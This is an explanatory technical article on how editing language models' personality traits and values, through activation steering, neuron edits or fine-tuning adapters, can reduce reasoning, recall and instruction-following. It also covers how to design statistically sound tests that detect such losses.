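# Capability loss from editing personality traits and values in language models

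## How traits and values are edited, and which abilities can suffer

A language model's personality and values are patterns in its replies that a reader would describe with words normally used for people, such as talkative or reserved, anxious or calm, and keen on achievement or on security. Developers sometimes change these patterns to create a character for a game or to give an assistant a warmer manner. They can retrain the model, which changes its parameters, or they can leave the parameters alone and change the numbers the model computes while it runs. Either kind of change is a *trait edit* if it targets a personality trait and a *value edit* if it targets a value. Both can cause a *capability loss*, which is an unintended decline in reasoning, factual recall, instruction following or fluency.

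Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, used an existing method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, less open to experience, meaning more conventional and fonder of routine. The method shifts the activity of about 32,000 of the model's internal units. The model solved 75.36% of a standard set of school arithmetic problems before the edit and about 9% after it. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, had measured a loss of only 4.1 points for the same trait, model and stated strength. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

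### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its *weights* are numbers set during training, about eight billion of them in Llama-3-8B, and they stay the same between conversations. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from the weights and the input text, so they differ with every token.

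Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of four models compared in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and passes through 32 layers. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers added, so a change at one point can affect the rest of the computation, including the parts that do arithmetic.

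Each layer also contains *neurons* (14,336 in Llama-3-8B). A neuron computes one number for each token and adds its own fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that number.

### Edits that act while the model runs

*Activation steering* changes the activations and leaves the weights alone, usually by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream. The standard recipe is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. The experimenter writes pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour of interest. In the original version, both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question. One half ends with the answer letter that fits the behaviour and the other with the letter that fits its opposite. The experimenter runs the model on both and records the residual stream at one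 chosen layer, at the position of the letter. Call these recordings $h^+$ and $h^-$. The *steering vector* is their mean difference over all $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Since the question is the same in both halves, most of what the model computes about its subject cancels out. What remains is, with luck, the behaviour. While the model writes its reply, the steering program adds a multiple of this vector to the stream $x$ at the chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

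$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the *edit strength*. A positive value pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative value pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the largest effects around layer 13. They targeted behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, but the method isn't specific to behaviours, and other researchers have since used it for values.

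The same $\alpha$ can be a small change at one layer and a large one at another, because the residual stream vector is longer in some layers and models than in others. Raj therefore also reports a *relative strength*, $\eta$, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer.

A *neuron edit* is more selective, at least in principle. It changes the activations of chosen neurons and no others. To choose them, Deng and colleagues had the model answer tens of thousands of questions about everyday situations, once in the role of a person high in a trait and once in the role of a person low in it. For each neuron they counted how often its activation was above zero in the two roles. The difference between those two frequencies is $\delta$, and a neuron qualifies if $\delta$ exceeds ten percentage points in either direction. The edit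 then replaces the neuron's activation $n$ as follows:

$$n' = \begin{cases} n + \gamma \, a_{95} \, f(\delta) & \text{if the neuron goes with the target} \\ \min(0, n) & \text{if it goes with the opposite} \\ n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{95}$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's own activation, which it normally exceeds on only one token in twenty. The weight $f(\delta)$ is about 0.38 for a neuron that barely qualifies and approaches 1 for a neuron with a large difference. The strength $\gamma$ was 1.4, so the edit raises a strongly associated neuron's activation by nearly 1.4 times $a_{95}$ on every token, whatever the text is about. It also prevents the opposing neurons from going above zero. Zheng and colleagues report that the procedure selects 31,790 neurons for low openness, about 7% of those in the model. The selection rule doesn't check whether a neuron also has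 other functions.

Later versions are gentler. The method that Zheng and colleagues propose changes about 0.5% of neurons, adding to each a multiple of its mean difference between high-trait and low-trait texts. This amounts to CAA applied only to those neurons. For value edits, *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies activations instead of adding to them. It measures the similarity $s$ between the pattern that each neuron writes and a direction in the residual stream that represents the value. The neuron's activation $m$ then becomes $m' = m\,(1 + \mathrm{sign}(m)\,\mathrm{sign}(s)\,\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the edit. This always shifts the neuron's contribution towards the value, in proportion to how active the neuron already was. A neuron at zero therefore stays at zero, whereas Deng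 and colleagues' formula would raise it.

### Edits that change the weights

A *weight edit* is a lasting change to the model's parameters, usually made by *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects prompts, each with a reply in the desired personality, then adjusts the weights in many small steps to make those replies more probable. Training maximises $\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens $y_t$, each given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the edit consists of as many numbers as the model has weights.

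Most experimenters on small budgets prefer a *LoRA adapter*, the invention of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. They freeze the original weight matrix $W$ and train only a correction to it:

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

$B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ a short, wide one, and the small dimension they share is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which Deng and colleagues used for their fine-tuned comparison model, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The multiplier $s$ scales the edit, as $\alpha$ does in steering. (Hu and colleagues write $s$ as $\alpha/r$, but their $\alpha$ is not the steering multiplier.) If $s = 1$ is the adapter as trained, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the edit and a negative value reverses it. Subtracting the correction restores the old weights, so an adapter is as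 removable as a steering vector if the developer keeps a copy. Developers can also add and subtract such corrections directly, without further training, which also counts as a weight edit.

Prompting is the baseline, since it edits neither weights nor activations. The experimenter writes "you are an extraverted person" or pastes in a paragraph describing such a person. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge model scored how strongly replies showed the target trait, from 1 to 5 in each direction, for a maximum total of 10. A detailed prompt and the neuron edit both averaged 9.43, and fine-tuning averaged 9.61. An edit that reduces accuracy therefore needs some advantage over prompting, such as fine control over the trait's strength or less variation between replies.

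### The traits and values that experimenters target

Nearly all trait edits target the *Big Five*, the most widely used personality model in psychology. Its traits are openness (imaginative and curious rather than conventional), conscientiousness (organised rather than spontaneous), extraversion (outgoing rather than reserved), agreeableness (cooperative and trusting rather than competitive and sceptical) and neuroticism (prone to anxiety and mood swings rather than even-tempered). Each trait can be raised or lowered, so a full experiment on one model involves ten edits. To score *trait expression*, experimenters either give the edited model a questionnaire written for humans or have a judge model rate its free-form replies.

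Most value edits use the *ten basic values* of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. In Schwartz's theory, some of these values are compatible and others conflict. Yang and colleagues test each value with 100 open-ended questions. Each question describes a situation where one course of action fits the value and another does not, and a judge model decides whether the reply favours the value.

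### The abilities at stake and the usual tests

These studies mostly measure reasoning with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person gets 6. Problems take two to eight steps, and the model writes out its working, but only the final number counts. A mistake at any step usually makes the final answer wrong, so the test detects damage that one-word answers might not reveal.

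*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which tests both knowledge and reasoning. It has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. In the original procedure, the model writes nothing. The experimenter takes whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so an edited model could keep its MMLU score and still be unable to finish a paragraph.

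Researchers commonly test *factual recall* with TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of questions from quiz websites. A typical question asks for the common name of solid carbon dioxide (dry ice). HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. To name the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple", a model must first identify him as Andrew Wood and then know that Wood had sung in Malfunkshun. HotpotQA tests reading if the experimenter supplies the articles and memory otherwise. Both versions are hard for small models. Zheng and colleagues' unedited Llama-3-8B matched only 13.0% of the answers exactly, which leaves little room for the score to fall after an edit.

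IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), tests *instruction following* with 541 prompts. A short program can check their requirements without a human or model grader. These include writing more than 400 words, using no commas, and answering entirely in lower case. A reply can meet such requirements without addressing the question well, so some experimenters also have a judge model score its *relevance*.

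*Fluency* is whether the text reads as coherent, grammatical language, and a judge model usually scores this too. Early edits often failed to keep text fluent. In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited personality with MEND, a technique designed for correcting single facts in a model's weights. The edited models did not always produce fluent text, and the incoherent replies had to be removed before scoring. However, good fluency is weak evidence about other abilities. Deng and colleagues' neuroticism edits averaged 9.91 out of 10 for fluency across the two directions, yet the high-neuroticism edit lowered the model's score by 7 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

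### What does not count as a capability loss

A trait edit is supposed to change how the model talks. Zheng and colleagues lowered a model's agreeableness and then asked it about a conflict at work; the reply opened with "Ugh, really?" and dismissed the matter as drama. Mao and colleagues wanted a neurotic model to describe the hype around the band Coldplay as a little overwhelming. A judge scoring overall quality might well mark such replies down for being ruder or more anxious than the originals, even though the edit was intended to make them so.

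The distinction between a change in manner and a loss of ability is less clear when the new manner interferes with a task. Deng and colleagues' high-extraversion edit lowered the score on the strict version of IFEval by 5.2 points, compared with 2.2 for the low-extraversion edit. Part of the larger drop may come from chattiness, since a talkative reply is more likely to exceed a word limit. It still counts as a loss, because a developer who asks for a talkative model has not asked for one that ignores explicit instructions.

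Shifts in traits or values that the developer did not target are a separate problem from capability loss. Yang and colleagues call this *value leakage* and show that steering a model towards achievement with an earlier method also strengthened two other values, power and stimulation. Leakage is a targeting error and can occur without any loss of ability.

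## Designing a test that can detect a capability loss

The low-openness edit reduced arithmetic accuracy far more in Zheng and colleagues' tests than in Deng and colleagues', although the model and the stated strength were the same. The two groups must have run the edit or the test differently. A developer who wants to measure how much capability an edit removes therefore has to be careful about the test as well as the edit, starting with the choice of comparison.

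### The baseline

The edited model should be compared with the same model without the edit. Both should answer the same questions, with the same prompt template, maximum reply length, marking rules and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. A score from the model's release notes is not a suitable baseline, since it probably comes from different prompts and marking rules. A better baseline comes from running the editing code with the strength set to zero. This also exposes bugs, because the output should match that of the untouched model.

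Some models can reason at length before they answer, and for these the reasoning setting has to match too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned one such model on medical advice, varying the harmful share. With reasoning on, its answers did not visibly change until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan was studying dispositions rather than abilities, but the example shows how much an edit's effect can depend on the reasoning setting.

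Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, in which the experimenter compares two runs of the same unedited model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. This noise is not always small. Kaplan cites earlier work in which the same version of a GPT model gave different answers 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

### Multiple choice and worked solutions

In the original MMLU scoring, a model gets a question right if it gives the correct letter a higher probability than the other three at a single position in the text. A worked solution to a GSM8K problem is much longer. The edit acts on every token, and each token becomes input for the next, so small errors can add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would solve about 85% of eight-step problems. If an edit lowered its accuracy to 95% per step, the model would solve about 66%. A multiple-choice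 test might show only the three-point drop in accuracy per step and miss the nineteen-point drop in problems solved.

Some damage can appear only in long replies. Raj collected free-form replies in sets of three, with one reply steered in each of two directions and one unsteered. In 12 of 288 sets, at least one reply was still unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Raj excluded those sets before a judge model scored the rest, which is defensible when the aim is to score behaviour. A capability test should count a reply that never ends as a failure, because otherwise the average excludes the worst damage. Raj's steered models also lost accuracy in arithmetic on average, even though the steering settings were chosen to protect performance on three multiple-choice tests.

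Multiple-choice tests are still worth including because they take little compute, cover many subjects, and are less noisy. Recording the probability of the correct letter, instead of sampling an answer, removes the randomness of sampling, which cuts the variance of the score by two-thirds in an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). The two kinds of test are also more informative together. If the MMLU score holds steady while the GSM8K score collapses, the model has probably kept its knowledge but is failing to carry out, or to write down, a long computation.

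### How many questions

A test score is an estimate, because another sample of questions would have given a slightly different one. If a model gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two independent runs with scores $p_0$ and $p_1$, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

When two runs each score about 75% on 64 questions, the number of GSM8K problems Raj used per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 15 points. An experimenter could therefore miss a 10-point loss. With all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, the margin is 3.3 points.

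This calculation is wasteful when both models answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for the original and the edited model alike, and those say nothing about the edit. Miller therefore recommends a *paired* analysis, which looks at the change on each question. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the experimenter needs just two counts: $b$, the questions that turned from right to wrong, and $c$, those that turned from wrong to right. The loss is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

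$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that after editing, 90 of 1,000 questions turn from right to wrong and 50 turn from wrong to right. The loss is 4 points with a standard error of 1.18 points, so the paired 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3. If the original model scored 75%, the unpaired formula would give 0.1 to 7.9 for the same data. The width of the paired interval depends on how many answers changed. If 40 questions had turned wrong and none had turned right, the loss would still be 4 points, but the interval would be 2.8 to 5.2. Reports of edited models usually give only the total scores before and after editing, which aren't enough to calculate the paired interval.

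The same reasoning gives the number of questions to plan for. Let $d$ be the fraction of questions whose result changes in either direction and $\delta$ the smallest loss worth detecting. To detect it four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

If $d$ is 14%, as in the example, detecting a 3-point loss requires about 1,200 questions. Detecting a 1-point loss requires about 11,000, eight times the size of the GSM8K test set. Miller's example, which compares two different models, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference when the experimenter reads exact answer probabilities. If the experimenter instead samples one answer per question, Miller's formula gives about 3,900. Sampling several answers to each question and averaging them reduces that number, but not all the way to 969. Miller advises against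 lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

The standard error should account for results that are related to each other. Ten trait edits scored on the same 100 problems produce 1,000 results, but only 100 independent problems. Questions about the same passage are also related. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for this grouping.

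Testing ten trait edits on four tests also means making 40 comparisons. Even if no edit has any effect, about two of them will look significant at the 5% level by chance. The experimenter has to correct for this, and the correction can change the conclusions considerably. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics library for model evaluations, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after such a correction.

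If a 64-question test shows no statistically significant drop, the true drop could still be large. Kaplan asks that any report of no change state how large a change the test could have missed. Raj applies the same idea to accepting edits. An edit passes only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in score is above a limit set in advance, such as −3 points. Smaller tests give wider intervals, so they make an edit harder to pass under this rule, whereas they make it easier to pass if the only requirement is no significant drop.

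### Getting the answer out of the reply

Before a program can mark a worked solution, it has to find the final answer. *Strict* matching accepts a number only in a prescribed format, for example after the words "The answer is". *Flexible* matching accepts a number anywhere in a certain part of the reply, often the last number. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used flexible matching to score GSM8K after value edits, so a model that solved the problem but ignored the format still got credit.

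Strict matching can make a change in style look like a loss of arithmetic ability. Flexible matching avoids most of these errors, but a model's personality can still cause some. For example, a talkative model might correctly answer that each person gets 6 cookies, then add that this makes 2 a day until the weekend. A program that takes the last number would record 2 as the answer. It is best to report both scores, along with the share of replies in which the program found no answer. If the strict score falls and the flexible one doesn't, the model has probably become worse at following format instructions rather than at reasoning.

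On multiple-choice questions with four options, a score far below 25% must have a cause other than lost knowledge. A model that had lost all its knowledge and guessed would still get about 25% right, as would one that always answered B, provided the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. On 1,000 questions, chance alone will rarely push a guessing model below 22%. A model that scores 10% is most likely writing replies without a readable letter, such as a refusal to choose or a string of repeated words, which the scoring program marks wrong. Such replies can also make a model that still knows some of the answers look as if it is guessing. If only 40% of replies contain a letter and 60% of those letters are correct, the score is 24%. This check applies when the model writes its answer. When the experimenter picks the most probable of the four letters, every question gets an answer,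 and a severely damaged model will tend to score near 25%.

### Judge models for fluency

No simple program can score fluency, so experimenters usually ask another language model to do it, often on a coarse scale. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels, and the top one covers everything that is fluent "with at most minor issues". Text can become noticeably stiffer or more repetitive and still get the top score. A finer scale doesn't help much if nearly all replies reach the top of it, as they did with the neuroticism edits of Deng and colleagues.

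A partial remedy is to use the judge's probabilities instead of its single most likely score. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate 67 behaviours from 1 to 4 and averaged the four possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. This average falls when the judge still favours a 4 but is less certain of it. Random steering vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007, while the smallest effect the design could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93).

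Agreement between two automatic judges suggests that their scores aren't mostly noise, but only human ratings can reveal mistakes the judges share. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared an automatic judge of free-form replies with three human raters. The judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.562, where 1 would be perfect agreement on every category. This was below their calibration standard, so they treated its scores as only descriptive. Raj did not check automatic scores against human ratings and lists this as a limitation.

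Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still measure change well, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after. This is doubtful for trait edits. If a judge gives higher fluency scores to long, cheerful replies, an edit towards extraversion will raise those scores by making replies longer and more cheerful, even if they are no more fluent. It would be sensible to have people rate a sample of edited and unedited replies without knowing which is which. The experimenter can also give the judge text with known damage, such as replies with some words scrambled, and see how much damage it takes to change the score.

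### Control edits

If the test finds a loss, the cause might be the trait or the editing itself. To tell these apart, researchers can run a *control edit*, which repeats the editing without the trait.

For activation steering, the simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. If it causes the same loss, the trait has little to do with it. If it causes a smaller loss, the interpretation is harder, because equal length doesn't mean equal disruption. A model's output is very sensitive to changes in some directions of the residual stream and hardly at all to changes in others. Luo and colleagues express this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the edited model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. For a small edit of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, it is approximately

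$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the strength of each control until it produces the same KL divergence as the real vector on unrelated, neutral prompts. If the trait vector still costs more accuracy than controls matched in this way, something about its particular direction is responsible.

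Another common control keeps the original text pairs but swaps the two labels in a random half of them before taking the mean difference. This often fails to remove the trait, which is its purpose, though it does preserve the texts and the procedure. Swapping the labels cancels most of the trait's direction, but it also cancels most of everything else, so scaling the short remaining vector back up can restore the trait. Among 320 shuffled vectors that Luo and colleagues made for a 14-billion-parameter model, a quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random vectors stayed within a few hundredths of zero. Using more text pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the trait component and the rest shrink at the same rate.

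Luo and colleagues tested whether a vector's effect on behaviour was specific. In a test for capability loss, the trait component left in shuffled vectors could be even more misleading. Some shuffled vectors point along the trait and others against it, so their effects on trait expression cancel when averaged. Their accuracy losses may not cancel, because pushing a model hard in either direction can damage it. A shuffled control might then show nearly the full loss, which would make the loss seem unrelated to the trait even if the trait caused it. Experimenters can guard against this by reporting the cosine similarity between each shuffled vector and the real one.

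The number of control vectors also limits the significance level a test can reach. If the real vector does more damage than all of 19 random ones, there is a one in 20 probability of that happening by chance. Luo and colleagues wanted a stricter 1% level across three kinds of control and found that 100 vectors of each kind could not reach it, so they used 320.

For weight edits, the equivalent is a neutral adapter from the same training pipeline. Nie and colleagues edited values by training models to give low ratings to survey statements about one value. As a control, they trained an adapter on the same prompts with the same procedure but left the model's own ratings unchanged. This isolates the effect of training on thousands of one-number answers, which could plausibly harm a model's ability to write out a solution. However, they compared the edited models' capabilities only with those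 of the original models, not with the control's, so a reader can't tell how much of any fall was due to the change in values.

A persona prompt also controls for the effect of the manner itself, because it makes the unedited model act out the trait. If a model that is only told to be extraverted already breaks more word limits, the developer shouldn't blame all of the edited model's loss on the edit to its activations or weights.

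### Settings and trait expression

The main adjustable settings of an edit are its strength and the layer where it is applied. An experimenter who tries nine strengths and reports the one with the smallest loss will tend to pick a result that looks good partly by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing them on another avoids this problem. Raj did this for seven behaviours in four models and never revised a choice after seeing the final test. With a permitted loss of 1 point, Raj selected 24 settings with nonzero strength that met the limit on the selection questions, but only 9 met it again on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 44 of 55 did. Raj notes that wide uncertainty intervals explain some of the failures at the 1-point limit, but a developer who had stopped after the selection stage would still have been too optimistic.

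The report should also give *trait expression* next to every loss. A small loss counts in an edit's favor only if the trait actually changed, since an edit that does nothing also causes no loss. Similarly, if one method loses 2 points of accuracy and another loses 8, the first may be better or may just be weaker. To find out, the experimenter runs both at several strengths, scores trait expression and accuracy at each, and compares the losses where expression is equal. This comparison at *matched expression* requires the same questionnaire or judge for both methods, and a scale on which neither has reached the maximum score.

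### FaithSteer-BENCH as a worked case

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, put several of these ideas into a fixed protocol. They tested CAA and three other ways of building a steering vector on eight behaviours, including refusal and hallucination. None is a personality trait or a Schwartz value, but the protocol would work for those too. For each method they chose the strength that produced the most target behaviour on a separate set of questions, then kept it fixed. A steered model had to pass three gates:

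1. The average probability of the answer that fits the target must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are further requirements on accuracy and on consistency across questions.
2. Mean accuracy on four multiple-choice tests may fall by at most 2 points. The tests are MMLU, RACE (reading comprehension), OpenBookQA (science) and GLUE (language understanding).
3. The target probability must keep at least 80% of its value when the questions come in awkward forms, such as a Chinese translation or Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

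They report the complete set of gates only for refusal, using two methods. The second method, ITI, trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations with the behaviour from those without it, then steers the model along the direction that best separates the two.

| Model | Method | Target probability (gain) | Change in mean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.77 (+0.12) | +1.5 |
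| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.77 (+0.12) | −11.25 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.75 (+0.08) | −0.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.75 (+0.08) | −6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.66 (+0.04) | −1.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.65 (+0.03) | −7.25 |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.58 (+0.16) | +0.25 |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.64 (+0.22) | −5.25 |

All eight combinations fail the first gate. On every model, CAA passes the second gate and ITI fails it. The table shows expression next to loss, so readers can see that CAA doesn't pass just because it is weaker. The two methods reach the same target probability on both Llama models and nearly the same on Qwen, although the protocol doesn't deliberately match expression.

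The mean over four tests hides large differences between them. ITI's fall of 11.25 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat combines falls of 18 in reading comprehension, 15 in science and 13 on MMLU with a rise of 1 on GLUE. The unedited model scored only 31% on GLUE, whose questions mostly have two or three options, so it was doing no better than guessing and its score had little room to fall. CAA's apparent gain of 1.5 points on the same model also comes mostly from GLUE. Steering with a principal component of the activation differences took this model from 47% to 25% on OpenBookQA, the chance level for four options. Counting how often it chose each letter would show whether it was guessing or repeatedly choosing the same one.

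Ding and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these changes, but their tables repeat the unedited models' scores for each of the eight behaviours, which provides something like a null test. The repeated scores should be identical, but they differ by up to 3 points on a single test and by less than 1 point in the four-test mean. The ITI losses are far larger than that. CAA's pass on Qwen is much less certain, because the score fell by 1.75 points against a limit of 2. Under Raj's rule, the experimenters would need tens of thousands of questions to confirm it.

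There are no control edits either. ITI does more damage than CAA, and the size of its edit seems the likelier explanation, because it moved the model's activations about 64 times as far. Ding and colleagues suggest instead that ITI's vector overlaps more with directions the model uses to answer questions, but the measured overlaps on Llama-2-7B-Chat are similar, at 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA. A random vector of the same length as ITI's would have tested whether size explains the damage.

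The third gate lacks a baseline because the tables include no unsteered score on the Base64-encoded questions. These questions have two options, and accuracy on them fell to between 42% and 50% for every model and both methods, which is about what guessing gives. The steering may have stopped working, or these small models may have been unable to decode the text in the first place. The gate is also easiest to pass when a method barely worked on ordinary questions. If the target probability on those questions is 0.62, guessing at 0.50 still retains 80% of it. The only combination to pass the third gate, CAA on Gemma-7B, started at 0.58.

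## Reasoning and factual recall after personality edits at inference time

Zheng and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of capability loss from personality edits. They made all ten Big Five edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each of two methods, Deng and colleagues' NPTI (neuron-based personality trait induction) and their own more selective DPN-LE. They gave each edited model 1,319 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA. Three other groups report almost no capability loss from their personality edits, but they used different edits and different tests, and one of them tested a system that had largely switched its edit off.

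### The losses from NPTI

To raise openness, NPTI boosts one group of 28,193 neurons and suppresses another of 31,790, and it does the reverse to lower openness. The groups for other traits are smaller, with as few as 10,278 neurons for high conscientiousness, and the average is a little under 22,000.

The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after each edit at strength 1.4. The TriviaQA and HotpotQA columns come from Zheng and colleagues, who measured scores of 66.4% and 13.0% for the unedited model. On GSM8K, the unedited model scored 75.4% in their tests and 77.9% in those of Deng and colleagues.

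| Edit | GSM8K (Zheng and colleagues) | GSM8K (Deng and colleagues) | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | −17.6 | −0.8 | −6.6 | +1.0 |
| Low openness | −66.0 | −4.1 | −11.5 | −1.9 |
| High conscientiousness | −5.2 | +0.3 | −1.8 | +3.1 |
| Low conscientiousness | −29.3 | −1.9 | −4.3 | +1.7 |
| High extraversion | −14.6 | −1.2 | −8.0 | +3.9 |
| Low extraversion | −60.3 | −3.4 | −7.0 | −2.3 |
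| High agreeableness | −15.1 | −1.1 | −5.4 | −4.0 |
| Low agreeableness | −33.2 | −3.2 | −5.7 | −0.6 |
| High neuroticism | −27.6 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −1.6 |
| Low neuroticism | −15.1 | −0.5 | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| *Mean, high-trait edits* | −16.0 | −1.0 | −5.1 | +0.5 |
| *Mean, low-trait edits* | −40.8 | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.5 |

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, arithmetic accuracy falls far more than recall. Editing the model toward low openness lowers its GSM8K score from 75% to 9% but leaves its TriviaQA score at 55%, so it can still read a question and give a sensible short answer. Reply length may explain much of the difference. If the edit gave each token a 1.4% chance of ruining the reply, a five-token answer would avoid this 93% of the time, but a 150-token solution would do so only about 12% of the time, which is roughly the fraction of its GSM8K score that the low-openness model kept.

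The HotpotQA results are mostly noise. With 1,000 questions and a 13% baseline, the unpaired 95% margin is about 3 points, and most of the changes are smaller than that. TriviaQA has a margin of about 4 points, so the average loss of 5 to 6 points is probably real, although some of the individual losses might not be. The TriviaQA scoring is also odd. The unedited model has an exact-match score of 66.4 but an F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, of only 60.6. An exact match earns full F1 credit, so F1 can't be lower if both scores use the same list of accepted answers. Zheng and colleagues presumably used different lists.

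Edits that boost more neurons tend to cause larger arithmetic losses. The high-conscientiousness edit boosts the fewest neurons and causes the smallest loss, while the low-openness edit boosts the most and causes the largest. The five low-trait edits rank in the same order by neurons boosted as by arithmetic loss. High neuroticism is an exception, since it boosts only 19,211 neurons but causes the largest loss of any high-trait edit.

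### Three measurements of the same edit

The two GSM8K columns rank the edits in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, and for each of the five traits the same direction of edit does more damage in both. But the losses Zheng and colleagues found are on average about 15 times as large, for both high-trait and low-trait edits. Both groups therefore seem to have measured the same kind of damage, and something in the set-up made it much larger in one case.

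A third group, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), also found large losses. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* applied NPTI to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, all ten edits lowered the score in all four models. Low extraversion caused the largest average loss, 39.5 points. Across their tests, openness and extraversion affected scores the most, and the high setting scored better on average than the low one for every trait except neuroticism.

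The exact sizes may not be reliable. Their unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 40% on the strict version of IFEval, an instruction-following test, while Deng and colleagues measured 76%. A problem with the prompts or settings probably caused the lower score.

Changing only the prompt can greatly change GSM8K scores. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026), an unedited 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved about 20% of the problems when given only the question, and 64% when also told to reason step by step and put the final number on a marked line. Deng and colleagues used the test settings in Meta's documentation, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe their prompt or how they extracted answers. If the edit makes a model stop writing answers in the expected form, a strict grading program would record a large drop in score even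 if the model could still do the arithmetic.

A difference in effective strength could also be responsible. *Cross-Family Universality* reports that steering the Mistral model either way along a direction associated with maths cut accuracy from 64% to below 40% at the moderate setting and to 4–7% at the strongest. Strong random vectors also disrupted arithmetic. Because accuracy falls so steeply as strength increases, a small difference in the code, such as whether the edit also acts on the prompt's tokens, might turn a 4-point loss into a 60-point one.

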